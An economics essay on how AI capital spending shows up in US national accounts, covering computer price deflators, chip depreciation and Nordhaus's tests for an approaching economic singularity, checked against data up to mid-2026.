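
The real investment recorded for each dollar of AI capex also depends on a price index. New servers rarely match last year's, so statisticians must judge how much of a price change reflects a change in quality. If a new chip costs the same as the old one but is faster, a fully quality-adjusted deflator records a fall in price, while one that ignores speed records no change.

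### One year's spending under three deflators

Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, US business investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose by 73.3% in dollars, according to April data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. To get real growth, BEA in effect calculates

real growth = (1 + growth in dollars) ÷ (1 + change in price) − 1

The deflator for this category, BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, rose 5.0% over the same year. That gives real growth of about 65%, close to the 65.4% in BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment*.

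The chip data from Soto and colleagues would give a very different result. They divide the price of each leading AI chip by its speed, in trillions of operations per second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost about $38 per unit of speed. The H100 cost $25 in 2022 and the B200 $15 in 2025, an average decline of 20% a year. They also divide price by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. By that measure, the cost rose from the A100 to the H100 before falling, and the average decline was only 6% a year.

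| Deflator | Price change over the year | Real growth of the same spending |
|---|---|---|
| BEA's index for computers | +5% | 65% |
| Nvidia chips, per unit of memory bandwidth | −6% | 84% |
| Nvidia chips, per unit of speed | −20% | 117% |

The chip-based figures are exaggerated for the category as a whole, which also includes laptops, printers and the rest of the server. It is unclear which feature of a chip to measure. Speed matters a great deal for training a model, while bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model can answer users. Nvidia's B300, released six months after the B200, cost about 16% more per unit of speed and per unit of bandwidth, partly because it has more memory, which neither measure captures.

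The choice of deflator affects GDP growth much less than it might appear from the table. Computers were about 0.7% of GDP in early 2025, so replacing 65% growth with 117% would add almost 0.4 percentage points to their contribution before subtracting imports. But BEA would have to apply the same deflator to imported computers, and Furman puts the imported share at close to 90%, so GDP growth would rise by only about 0.04 points. The effect on the capital stock would be far larger, because imported servers count there in full.

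### What prices did

BEA's deflator for computers fell almost continuously for decades, by more than 20% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 10% a year in the following decade and only 1% a year in the 2010s. It then rose by 8% between 2020 and 2025 and by another 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Because of that last increase, Soto and colleagues attribute less growth to computers that quarter than the dollar figures imply.

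Prices have kept rising since. The economist Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annualized rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Rainey's figure of 37.4% for growth in computer investment that quarter is adjusted for price changes, so spending in dollars must have risen at a rate of around 55%.

Memory is a large part of the explanation. AI chips need a fast, expensive kind of memory, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production. The export price of Korean memory chips rose 28% in the year to May 2026, according to Soto and colleagues. Rugaber (2026), in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*, reports that the prices of some memory chips will have risen by as much as 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026, though this is an extreme case and partly a forecast.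 In June, Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reported that buyers could expect prices to rise another 40 to 50% within a quarter.

Carollo and colleagues find that price increases linked to AI have been large enough to raise headline inflation. These include increases in software prices, which are also hard to adjust for quality. If a company charges 10% more for its spreadsheet program after adding an AI assistant, some of the increase pays for a better product, but customers who never use the assistant pay more for the same thing.

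The price of a given amount of computing can fall even when server prices rise. Suppose last year's server goes from $100 to $105 because memory costs more, while a new model sells for $150 and does twice the work. A price index that tracks the old server rises 5%, but a buyer of the new one pays 25% less per unit of work than a year earlier.

BEA's index probably misses some of that second effect. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, describe statistical agencies as cautious about quality adjustment and cite earlier research in which official deflators understated how fast semiconductor prices were falling. In its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA announced better deflators for consumer software, legal services and investment advice, but none for business computers. The update also opened data through early 2026 to revision,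 so the index figures here may have changed slightly.

### AI output growing by 2,000% a year

Korinek and McKelvey make a much bigger quality adjustment, and they apply it to data centers' output rather than to the machines inside them. They estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by 2,290% and 2,271%.

One estimate of the value of AI computing starts from projections of the electricity that AI data centers use, converts them into hours of work by each type of chip, and multiplies the hours by rental rates. The result is $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. This is the rental value of chips in operation, so it isn't comparable with capex. For lack of data, half of the computing is assumed to go to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models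 for users.

For inference, they track the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token, a fragment of a word, falls by about 97% a year. But models also give longer answers to the same benchmark questions, by a factor of 2.2 each year, which reduces the fall in price to 94%. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much inference as it did a year earlier. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025, so

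2.4 × 16 ≈ 39 times as much inference output

Training output grew more slowly, to almost nine times its earlier level. The physical amount of computing roughly tripled, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about 65%. Averaging the multiples of 39 and 9 gives 24, or growth of about 2,300%.

The headline number depends on choices made at each step. BEA's usual formula values output at both years' prices and averages the two results, which would give about 1,750% here. If a dollar bought only three times as much useful inference each year, instead of 16 times as much, growth would be around 700%. These rates are still very high, so the more serious doubt is whether benchmark scores measure anything that users value. Someone who wants a recipe gains little from a model that has become better at graduate physics. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between benchmark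 scores and value to users uncertain, and note that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. These users don't get the savings recorded in an index of the cheapest adequate model.

Even if the 2,000% figure is right, it doesn't show up in GDP for several reasons. GDP weights each activity by the dollars spent on it, and $90 billion was only 0.3% of the economy in 2024. Most AI output is also an intermediate input, so it raises GDP only if the businesses that buy it produce more. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that GDP measures market transactions, and free chatbots have no sales to count. The official deflators also include no price decline close to 94% a year.

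Semiconductors followed a similar pattern for decades. Each generation of chips did far more per dollar, but prices fell nearly as fast as output grew, so the industry's share of GDP stayed modest.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products, they would have added 2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't think mismeasurement of AI is yet large enough to change the headline figures much, but they are concerned about the future. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so the gains were limited by how much people had time to do. If AI can replace workers, that limit weakens. Buyers would then compare AI's price with wages rather than with the price of last year's model, so prices might fall more slowly and more of the growth in AI output would reach GDP. The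 2,000% figure is therefore better evidence of growth in capacity than of growth in production that people want.

### Gross and net product

That capacity also wears out. GDP makes no deduction for this, but net domestic product does:

net domestic product = GDP − depreciation

Depreciation includes obsolescence as well as physical wear. It is especially large for data centers because servers last a few years, while railway track or fiber can last for decades. Carpinelli and colleagues say the most critical cost for cloud companies is writing off their physical investment, and they see short reinvestment cycles as a medium-term risk to the economy.

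The table shows what would happen if US investment in computers stayed at its second-quarter 2026 rate of $406 billion a year. It uses actual spending for earlier years and assumes, for simplicity, that each year's purchases lose value evenly over the following five or three years. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Depreciation, five-year life | Net investment, five-year life | Depreciation, three-year life | Net investment, three-year life |
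|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 181 | 225 | 200 | 206 |
| 2027 | 233 | 173 | 285 | 121 |
| 2028 | 282 | 124 | 361 | 45 |
| 2029 | 333 | 73 | 406 | 0 |
| 2030 | 379 | 27 | 406 | 0 |
| 2031 | 406 | 0 | 406 | 0 |

In 2026, more than half of the spending adds to the stock of computers, whether they last three years or five, because most of the equipment is new. By 2031, all of the spending replaces old equipment. Gross investment is the same in every year, but the gap between gross and net product widens by $225 billion, or about 0.7% of today's GDP. Net product would grow more slowly than GDP, by about 0.13 percentage points a year with a five-year life, or by about 0.2 points a year with a three-year life, though only until 2029 in the three-year case.

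Imported servers further widen the gap between GDP and net product, relative to what they add to GDP. A $100 server from Taiwan adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but its depreciation reduces net product by $20 a year for five years. The United States gains only if the server adds more than $20 of output each year.

Computing power can keep growing even if net investment in dollars is zero. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 20% a year, a dollar spent on replacements in 2031 will buy about three times as much computing as a dollar spent in 2026. If memory shortages keep pushing prices up instead, companies will have to spend more just to maintain the computing power they have.

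### How long does an AI chip last?

Large technology companies generally write off their servers over five to six years. In 2025 Meta lengthened its schedule to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Servers that cost $60 billion reduce annual profit by $10 billion if they are written off over six years, and by $20 billion if they are written off over three.

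Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were depreciating their chips too slowly, given a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion over 2026–2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on experience, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still in heavy use.

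Electricity gives owners a reason to replace chips early. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the amount of AI computing in the US more than tripled in 2025 while the cost of powering it doubled, so each dollar of electricity ran about 55% more computing. An owner who can't get a bigger power connection for a data center may do better to scrap working chips and use the electricity for new ones.

Where power is available, though, an old chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds its low running costs. The server rack in Carpinelli and colleagues' payback calculation cost about $190,000 a year to run, against a list rent of at least $6.6 million a year. If the rent fell by 20% a year, it would take about 16 years to drop to the running costs. Even at 40% a year, it would take about seven years, by which time many of the chips might have failed.

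Nvidia is probably right that chips can stay in use for six years, but depreciation measures lost value, so length of use doesn't settle how quickly chips depreciate. If rental prices fell by 40% a year, a chip could run profitably for seven years and still earn 78% less per hour after three years than when new. A six-year schedule that spreads the cost evenly would then record the loss much too late. The shortages of 2026 support the longer lifetimes for now, because customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones.

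That support would disappear in a glut. Baker (2026), in *High-Priced Chips in Warehouses*, suspects that technology companies are already storing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, which lose value while earning nothing. He offers no count, and the amount would be startlingly large compared with the $271 billion that US businesses spent on all computers in 2025. But rising prices don't disprove his suspicion, because hoarding would also raise prices. If companies released stored chips, rents would fall, and owners short of power would probably shut down their oldest chips first.

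## What growth theory says an approaching singularity would look like

The history of semiconductors shows that cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make an economy grow faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and revised in 2017, the Yale economist William Nordhaus argues that whether growth takes off depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs to production, such as labor, energy and materials. If it can replace them easily, growth speeds up, perhaps without limit; otherwise, better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy as a whole.

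### The model

Nordhaus reduces the economy to two inputs. K is information capital, and A is how much each unit of it can do, so AK is the effective amount of capital. L is everything else, which he calls labor. A fixed share of output goes into new capital each year. The model gives

growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, α also equals capital's share of income.

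Whether α rises or falls depends on the production function, the formula that turns inputs into output:

output = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The constant a sets capital's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch inputs when prices change. If σ is 1.25 and capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.25% more capital per worker. The quantity rises by more than the price falls, so capital's share of total cost goes up.

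If σ equals 1, the two changes cancel, capital's share stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If σ is below 1, capital's share shrinks toward zero as computers get cheaper, and growth in output per person also falls toward zero because the model has no other source of progress. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises toward 100%. Output then depends almost entirely on machines. Part of that output becomes more machines, and each year's machines are better than the last, so the growth rate keeps rising.

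Nordhaus's working definition of a singularity is economic growth above 20% a year. Output growing that fast can still be finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus doesn't distinguish this from a singularity in the mathematical sense, where output would become infinite on a particular day.

In his simulation, labor is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth rises past the top of the chart after about 70 years. The growth equation shows why the early decades look unremarkable. If capital initially receives a third of income and its quantity grows by 5% a year, output grows by ⅓ × (10% + 5%), or 5%. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%, which implies that the quantity of capital is then growing by about 15% a year.

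The time capital's share takes to rise depends heavily on σ. The following table shows how long the share would take to rise from a third to 80% if effective capital per worker grew by a constant 15% a year. In the full model, that growth accelerates, so the later stages would go faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | Required increase in effective capital per worker | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6 billion-fold | 164 |
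| 1.25 | 33,000-fold | 74 |
| 1.5 | 512-fold | 45 |
| 2 | 64-fold | 30 |

A starting share of one third of income is generous, because actual capital includes houses and trucks, which don't improve by 10% a year. If information capital started with 5% of income and σ was 1.25, the wait would be about 155 years at the same constant rate.

### What should move, and in which direction

In the growth equation, productivity growth rises as weight shifts to the input that improves fastest. Nordhaus doesn't consider this a strong test of an approaching singularity, because productivity growth can pick up for many other reasons.

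Capital's share of income should rise. If information capital can readily replace other kinds of capital, its share of the capital stock should also rise, approaching 100% near the singularity.

As information equipment makes up a larger share of capital purchases, the average price of capital goods should fall faster. Suppose computers and other information equipment get 10% cheaper each year while the prices of other capital goods stay the same. The average price of capital goods then falls by 1% a year when information equipment is a tenth of purchases, and by 5% a year when it is half.

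Wages should accelerate too. With this production function, they grow at the growth rate of output per worker divided by σ, or four-fifths of that rate when σ is 1.25, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero even as total income becomes enormous. By year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year.

The wage prediction depends, though, on the assumption that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which machines can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of capital. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the 19th century, who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium until adding machines arrived.

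The last sign, a rising ratio of capital to output, is the most disputed. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise faster and faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of regularly updated indicators, omits it because each unit of capital should eventually produce more and more output, which would make the ratio fall.

Both can be right, because they count capital differently. In Nordhaus's model, the ratio of effective capital (AK) to output rises and then levels off as the two become proportional. Without the quality adjustment, capital (K) eventually falls relative to output. The official capital-output ratio therefore depends on the deflator. If BEA's price index for computers doesn't fully capture the improvement in AI chips, the official capital stock understates the increase in effective capital.

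Predictions about interest rates also conflict. Nordhaus writes that rates would fall to zero as growth accelerates, but his equations imply that they would rise, because output per unit of capital keeps rising and the return on capital rises with it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects higher rates, partly for this reason and partly because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save.

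Nordhaus puts the most weight on the two share tests, which he calls "substitution tests." A share reflects both the price of computers and the number bought, and neither alone can show whether substitution is easy. If the price falls by 10% and firms buy 5% more, spending falls by about 5%, and computers matter less to the economy despite being cheaper and more numerous. If firms buy 20% more, spending rises by 8%. Information can come to dominate the economy only if spending keeps rising as prices fall.

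### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus changed his list of tests between versions of the paper. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarizes the original six, which included capital-goods prices and wages. The 2017 draft replaces those two with the elasticity of substitution and a check for unmeasured productivity growth. The published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), has the same six tests as the draft.

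| Test | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Total factor productivity grew 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital-output ratio | Fell slowly after 1960, then nearly leveled off | Negative |
| Information capital's share of the capital stock | Rose, especially for software and research | Positive |
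| Capital-goods prices (original list) | Fell slowly, apart from computers | Negative |
| Wage growth (original list) | Slowed | Negative |
| Elasticity of substitution (later lists) | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Unmeasured productivity (later lists) | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

Both positive results suggest that a singularity would be distant. Nordhaus finds that capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, if its trend continued. The date may be even later, since he suspects that housing and measurement problems explain part of the rise. Information capital's share of the capital stock would take more than a century to reach 80% if it kept growing at its 1960–2012 rate.

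The second extrapolation is especially sensitive to the growth rate. A share that starts at 10% takes 105 years to reach 80% if it grows by 2% a year, but only 22 years if it grows by 10%. Nordhaus also found that computers and information processing equipment had lost share in the most recent period he studied, so his positive result came from software and research. A large enough hardware boom could change the trend he extrapolated.

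Nordhaus checked for unmeasured productivity by looking at industries outside computing. If statisticians miss improvements in the computers that airlines buy, airlines will appear to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured productivity will jump. He found no general jump of this kind between 1987 and 2014.

This check can't detect improvements in what consumers buy directly, and missing them could understate growth in the whole economy by up to about 0.25% a year. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP, and Nordhaus considers 10% a year the upper limit on how much their productivity growth is understated. He miscalculates the product as 0.025% and dismisses the effect as tiny. His conclusion probably survives because 10% is an upper limit, but 0.25% is large compared with productivity growth of 1% a year.

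### Would the tests notice in time?

The introduction to the 2021 version describes the tests as able to give "early warning signs." Critics doubt that the tests would warn of an abrupt change. If AI becomes economically important only after crossing some threshold, such as being able to do most research without people, data from before the threshold won't show the change coming. Commenters on the forum post also object that Nordhaus relies on a few decades of data and a very specific model of technological change.

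The simulation partly supports this objection. With σ at 1.25 and capital's share of income starting at a third, that share rises by only about 0.6 percentage points in the first year. The US share was rising by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000. An economy 70 years from a singularity and one with a modest drift in profits would look much the same on this test for a long time.

Even so, the model implies decades of warning if σ stays constant, but Nordhaus sees no reason why it should. If AI learned to do a large group of tasks that only people could do before, σ might jump from just above 1 to 2, which data from the 1990s can't rule out. The wait in the earlier table would then shrink from over a century to 30 years.

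Defenders of the tests can reply that capital takes time to build. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of GDP and a tenth of it is information capital. For information capital to become half of the total, with other capital unchanged, the country would have to add information capital worth 2.4 years of GDP. Even if it spent a fifth of GDP on this every year, beyond replacing worn-out equipment, the buildup would take 12 years and be visible in national data. This argument doesn't apply to better software, because a new AI model can run on chips that are already installed, so output could accelerate well before information capital dominated the stock.

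A singularity might not push information capital's share toward 100%. One commenter on the forum doubts both the very high share and the slow growth of physical capital in Nordhaus's model. If AI could run robots and factories cheaply, companies would presumably want many more of them. Information capital's share might level off at, say, 40% while the economy grew explosively.

National figures can also attribute AI's effects to the wrong industry. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) note in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that a firm renting AI through the cloud is in effect using capital, but the accounts treat the rent as an ordinary business expense. The capital income therefore appears in the technology industry, not in the industry where AI replaces labor. A few leading AI companies account for so much of the investment that changes in the totals may reflect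 those companies alone. Firms have to reorganize before they can replace much labor, so income shares lag behind falling prices.

These problems argue for tracking shares industry by industry and for watching the rental price of AI alongside them. Bontadini and colleagues use a simple relationship:

change in log(AI capital's share ÷ labor's share) = (σ − 1) × change in log(wage ÷ AI rental price)

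If AI gets much cheaper relative to wages and its share of income barely moves, either the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor (σ) is close to 1 or firms haven't yet reorganized. Only later data can distinguish the two explanations.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that US data contradicted most of Nordhaus's original predictions, but objects more broadly that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. In other models, growth explodes because better technology makes research more productive. Nordhaus mentions these models but tests only for substitution. An acceleration led by research might appear first in productivity, which Nordhaus considers a less specific test.

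### Bottlenecks

Other economists think a singularity is harder to reach than even Nordhaus's model implies. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applies William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of GDP. Farming, for example, became so productive that people now spend little of their income on food. As these industries shrink, growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

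Nordhaus found signs of this in US household spending. Across 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a slight share of spending. The effect on growth was very small, about −0.1% a year. Telecommunications, internet services and similar products were an exception. As a group, they gained share while their prices fell.

The same logic applies to tasks. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks, all done by people at first, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Machines then start doing some of the tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost.

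| Share of tasks automated | Output, if workers stay in their old jobs | Output, if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If automation made output unlimited and free in half of all tasks, the economy would become only two to four times as large. Most of the gain comes when few tasks are left to automate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these remaining tasks weak links. For example, computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

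Physical work may be the hardest of these links to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it also does. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labor remains necessary no matter how much computing power there is. If computing power is limited, human labor remains necessary even if the task is just very expensive to automate. Laws that reserve work for human lawyers or judges could have a similar effect. *GATE* (2025), a growth model of AI automation, allows for some bottlenecks but leaves out such rules.

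Past growth is consistent with weak links, though it also shows how much automation can contribute. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

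Projections of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040, which would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, describes a faster scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30%. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, and disagree mostly about how long each one will last, which can't be determined from the production function.

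*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a singularity that doesn't require easy substitution between tasks. As machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate in the others, which generates more data about how to do those tasks and speeds up their automation. If saving never falls toward zero, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time.

Two forces then act on capital's share of income. With the elasticity of 0.5 used above,

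capital's share ÷ labor's share = (tasks automated ÷ tasks not automated)² ÷ (effective capital ÷ labor)

Doubling effective capital halves this ratio, which is Baumol's effect. Raising the automated portion of tasks from 50% to 60% multiplies it by 2.25. If both happen, the ratio rises by about 12%. Capital's share can therefore rise even when σ between tasks is well below 1, if automation spreads quickly enough. Nordhaus's test of the elasticity could fail in such an economy, while his test of capital's share would still work.

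Nordhaus answers two other versions of the bottleneck argument. The first is that energy and materials may be too limited to sustain growth. He replies that the amount needed per unit of output can fall dramatically. ENIAC, an early computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, roughly 10 trillion times as much as a desktop computer does now. The second is that people keep inventing new tasks for themselves as machines take over the old ones. He agrees that this has happened so far, but thinks superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appear.

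The energy example offers limited reassurance because it concerns computing, the activity that has improved most. Home building and nursing have not improved comparably. His second answer assumes, contrary to the bottleneck argument, that machines can do almost everything.

### Telling a singularity from a boom

A surge in AI capex is consistent with both an approaching singularity and an ordinary investment boom. Before a singularity, companies would buy more information capital because it could replace a growing share of their other inputs. In an ordinary boom, companies want more computers than they have, and spending rises temporarily while they buy them. Nordhaus's model holds total investment constant as a share of GDP, so only the mix of investment would have to change before a singularity.

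Suppose information capital makes up $10 of every $100 of capital. A fifth of it wears out each year, so companies spend $2 a year to replace it. One year they double their purchases to $4. In the boom, purchases then stay at $4, while in the takeoff they keep growing by 30% a year. Other capital stays at $90 in both cases.

| Year | Purchases, boom | Share of capital stock, boom | Purchases, takeoff | Share of capital stock, takeoff |
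|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 | 12% | $4.0 | 12% |
| 3 | $4.0 | 14% | $6.8 | 17% |
| 5 | $4.0 | 16% | $11.4 | 25% |
| 10 | $4.0 | 17% | $42.4 | 55% |

The two paths are identical in the first year. By the third, information capital's share of the capital stock has risen in both, so a rising share is also weak evidence at first. In the boom, the share never exceeds about 18%, because purchases eventually only replace worn-out equipment. Real booms usually build over several years, which would make the two paths even harder to tell apart early on.

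A jump in investment is therefore only weak evidence for a singularity over a boom. It is mainly evidence against a third possibility, that companies see no use for much more computing. How the other quantities change after the jump is better evidence.

| | Approaching singularity | Ordinary boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment flow | Jumps and shifts toward information capital, then keeps growing | Jumps and shifts toward information capital, then levels off or falls |
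| Capital stock | Information capital's share keeps rising, and effective capital outgrows output for a long time | Information capital's share rises for some years, then levels off |
| Prices | Quality-adjusted prices of capital goods fall faster and faster, apart from temporary shortages | Prices rise while suppliers are short of capacity and may drop in a glut |
| Income shares | Capital's share rises persistently, including in industries that only use AI | Profits rise, mostly among suppliers, and fall back when demand weakens |
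| Productivity | Growth keeps accelerating across many industries | Growth changes little, or rises for a while and returns to normal |

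## The singularity tests on data up to 2026

Nordhaus wanted economists to keep a running score of his tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched such a scoreboard on June 10 as the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab uses it to look for an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. As of July 1, 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of such a change.

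### Twelve indicators

The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain, and the capital-output ratio because a singularity could raise or lower it. It also leaves out unmeasured productivity for now because nobody publishes regular estimates, but the lab plans to add its own. It adds tests of output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure of capital's share along supply chains.

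| Rating on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; real interest rates; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labor productivity; energy consumption; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest supply-chain share in any industry |
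| Contradictory evidence | None |

The June version differed only in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's rating for real interest rates, which was neutral.

### How the lab assigns the ratings

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend line to data from about 1997 to 2019. It also estimates how long deviations from the line usually last, because a high value in one quarter tends to be followed by another. For indicators that are shares, it first calculates log(share ÷ (1 − share)), which, like a growth rate, can take any value.

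The lab then simulates many possible paths after 2019, allowing for uncertainty about the trend itself. These paths fluctuate around the level the trend line had reached in 2010 rather than continuing the trend. The lab compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one from the 80th to just below the 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence.

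Averaging over a year keeps one good quarter from changing a rating.

Holding the trend flat after 2010 has a much larger effect. A share that stood at 38% in 2010, rose by 0.3 percentage points a year until 2019, and then stopped rising would now be 40.7%. If the simulated values rarely exceeded 40%, its rating would be "strong," although the share had not changed since 2019. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this approach so that the persistence of earlier gains would count as evidence.

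A good argument for that choice is that capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off in Nordhaus's model, so the early part of the path would look like a long, steady rise. But a rating based on such a rise can't show that AI spending caused it. Comparing the rise with the old trend extended to 2026 would help test that, but the tracker doesn't make this comparison.

The number of positive ratings is also hard to interpret. If all 12 indicators were still fluctuating around their 2010 levels, about 2.4 of them should rate mild or strong by chance, and another 2.4 contradictory. Instead, six rate mild or strong and none rate contradictory. That would be unlikely by chance if the indicators were independent, but they overlap, since three measure the makeup of business assets and two measure energy.

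### Which ratings owe anything to AI spending?

Software and R&D have made up a growing share of business assets for decades, but buying servers reduces that share. Servers count as equipment, so they add to total assets but not to software and R&D. If businesses own $100 of assets, of which $14 is software and R&D, another $1 of servers reduces the share from 14% to 13.9%. AI companies raise this share only through the programs they write and the training runs they record as research.

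R&D rose from 5.3% of all US fixed assets at the end of 2023 to 5.7% at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). Over the same period, software rose only from 1.5% to 1.6% and equipment from 11.7% to 11.8%. These figures include government assets, and the R&D covers weapons and medicines as well as AI models.

The tracker's three asset indicators also relied on old data. BEA publishes detailed figures for private assets once a year, and in July 2026 the latest were for the end of 2024. Annualized investment in computers more than doubled between then and the second quarter of 2026, and the indicators' ratings presumably reflect none of that increase.

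That matters most for information processing equipment, whose share of business equipment has only regained its level of the early 2000s. FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* shows that companies invested $478 billion in such equipment in 2022 and $501 billion in 2024, an increase of just 5%. The recovery in its share therefore probably came more from purchases during the pandemic than from AI.

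Investment then rose by $125 billion to $627 billion in 2025. The increase is about 1.3% of the $9.3 trillion of equipment that businesses owned a year earlier, enough to raise the share by roughly one percentage point. This indicator should be the first of the three to reflect the build-out. A "strong" rating on 2025 data would be better evidence of AI's influence than either of the strong ratings in July.

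The lab describes software's share of software and R&D as increasing, but in the Federal Reserve's figures for the whole economy it fell from 22.3% to 22.0% during 2025. A large program of AI research can lower this share, because R&D is in the denominator.

Data centers are a plausible reason for the uptick in electricity generation, though they would use the same power in an ordinary boom.

### Nordhaus's table since 2012

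Nordhaus measured information capital as a share of all private fixed assets, including houses, and his figures ended in 2012. Updating them requires BEA's fixed-asset accounts. Arora (2026), the agency's director, recommends these accounts for judging capital's potential contribution to output. The accounts value assets at current cost, which is the cost of replacing them today, less depreciation.

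FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* lists all private fixed assets at $36.6 trillion in 2012 and $70.3 trillion in 2024. Dividing the equipment total in FRED's companion series by the 2024 figure gives equipment's exact share for that year. The other figures for 2024 are estimates or limits.

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business equipment | 17.3% | 19.0% | 15.5% | 13.2% |
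| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% | At least 3.1% |
| Computers and peripherals | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | About 0.4% |
| Software | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | At most 2.0% |
| Software and R&D | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.2% | At most about 7% |

The limit for information processing equipment comes from the tracker. This equipment was 24% of business equipment in 2012, and its share is now the highest since the early 2000s, so it must be above 24%. The limit for software assumes that businesses own all of it, although governments own some.

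The limit for software and R&D is looser. Poleg calculates in *What American Business Capital Is Made Of* that intellectual property (which also includes films and books) made up 15.1% of business assets in 2024. Private owners other than households and nonprofits held $38 trillion of assets, so intellectual property was worth up to about $5.7 trillion, or 8% of private capital. Films, books and similar works account for about one percentage point of that.

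Information equipment looks weaker as a share of all private capital than it does in the lab's tracker, which divides by equipment alone and so misses equipment's decline relative to buildings. To regain its 2012 share of all private capital, information equipment would have to make up 28% of business equipment. To regain its 1990 share, it would have to make up 34%.

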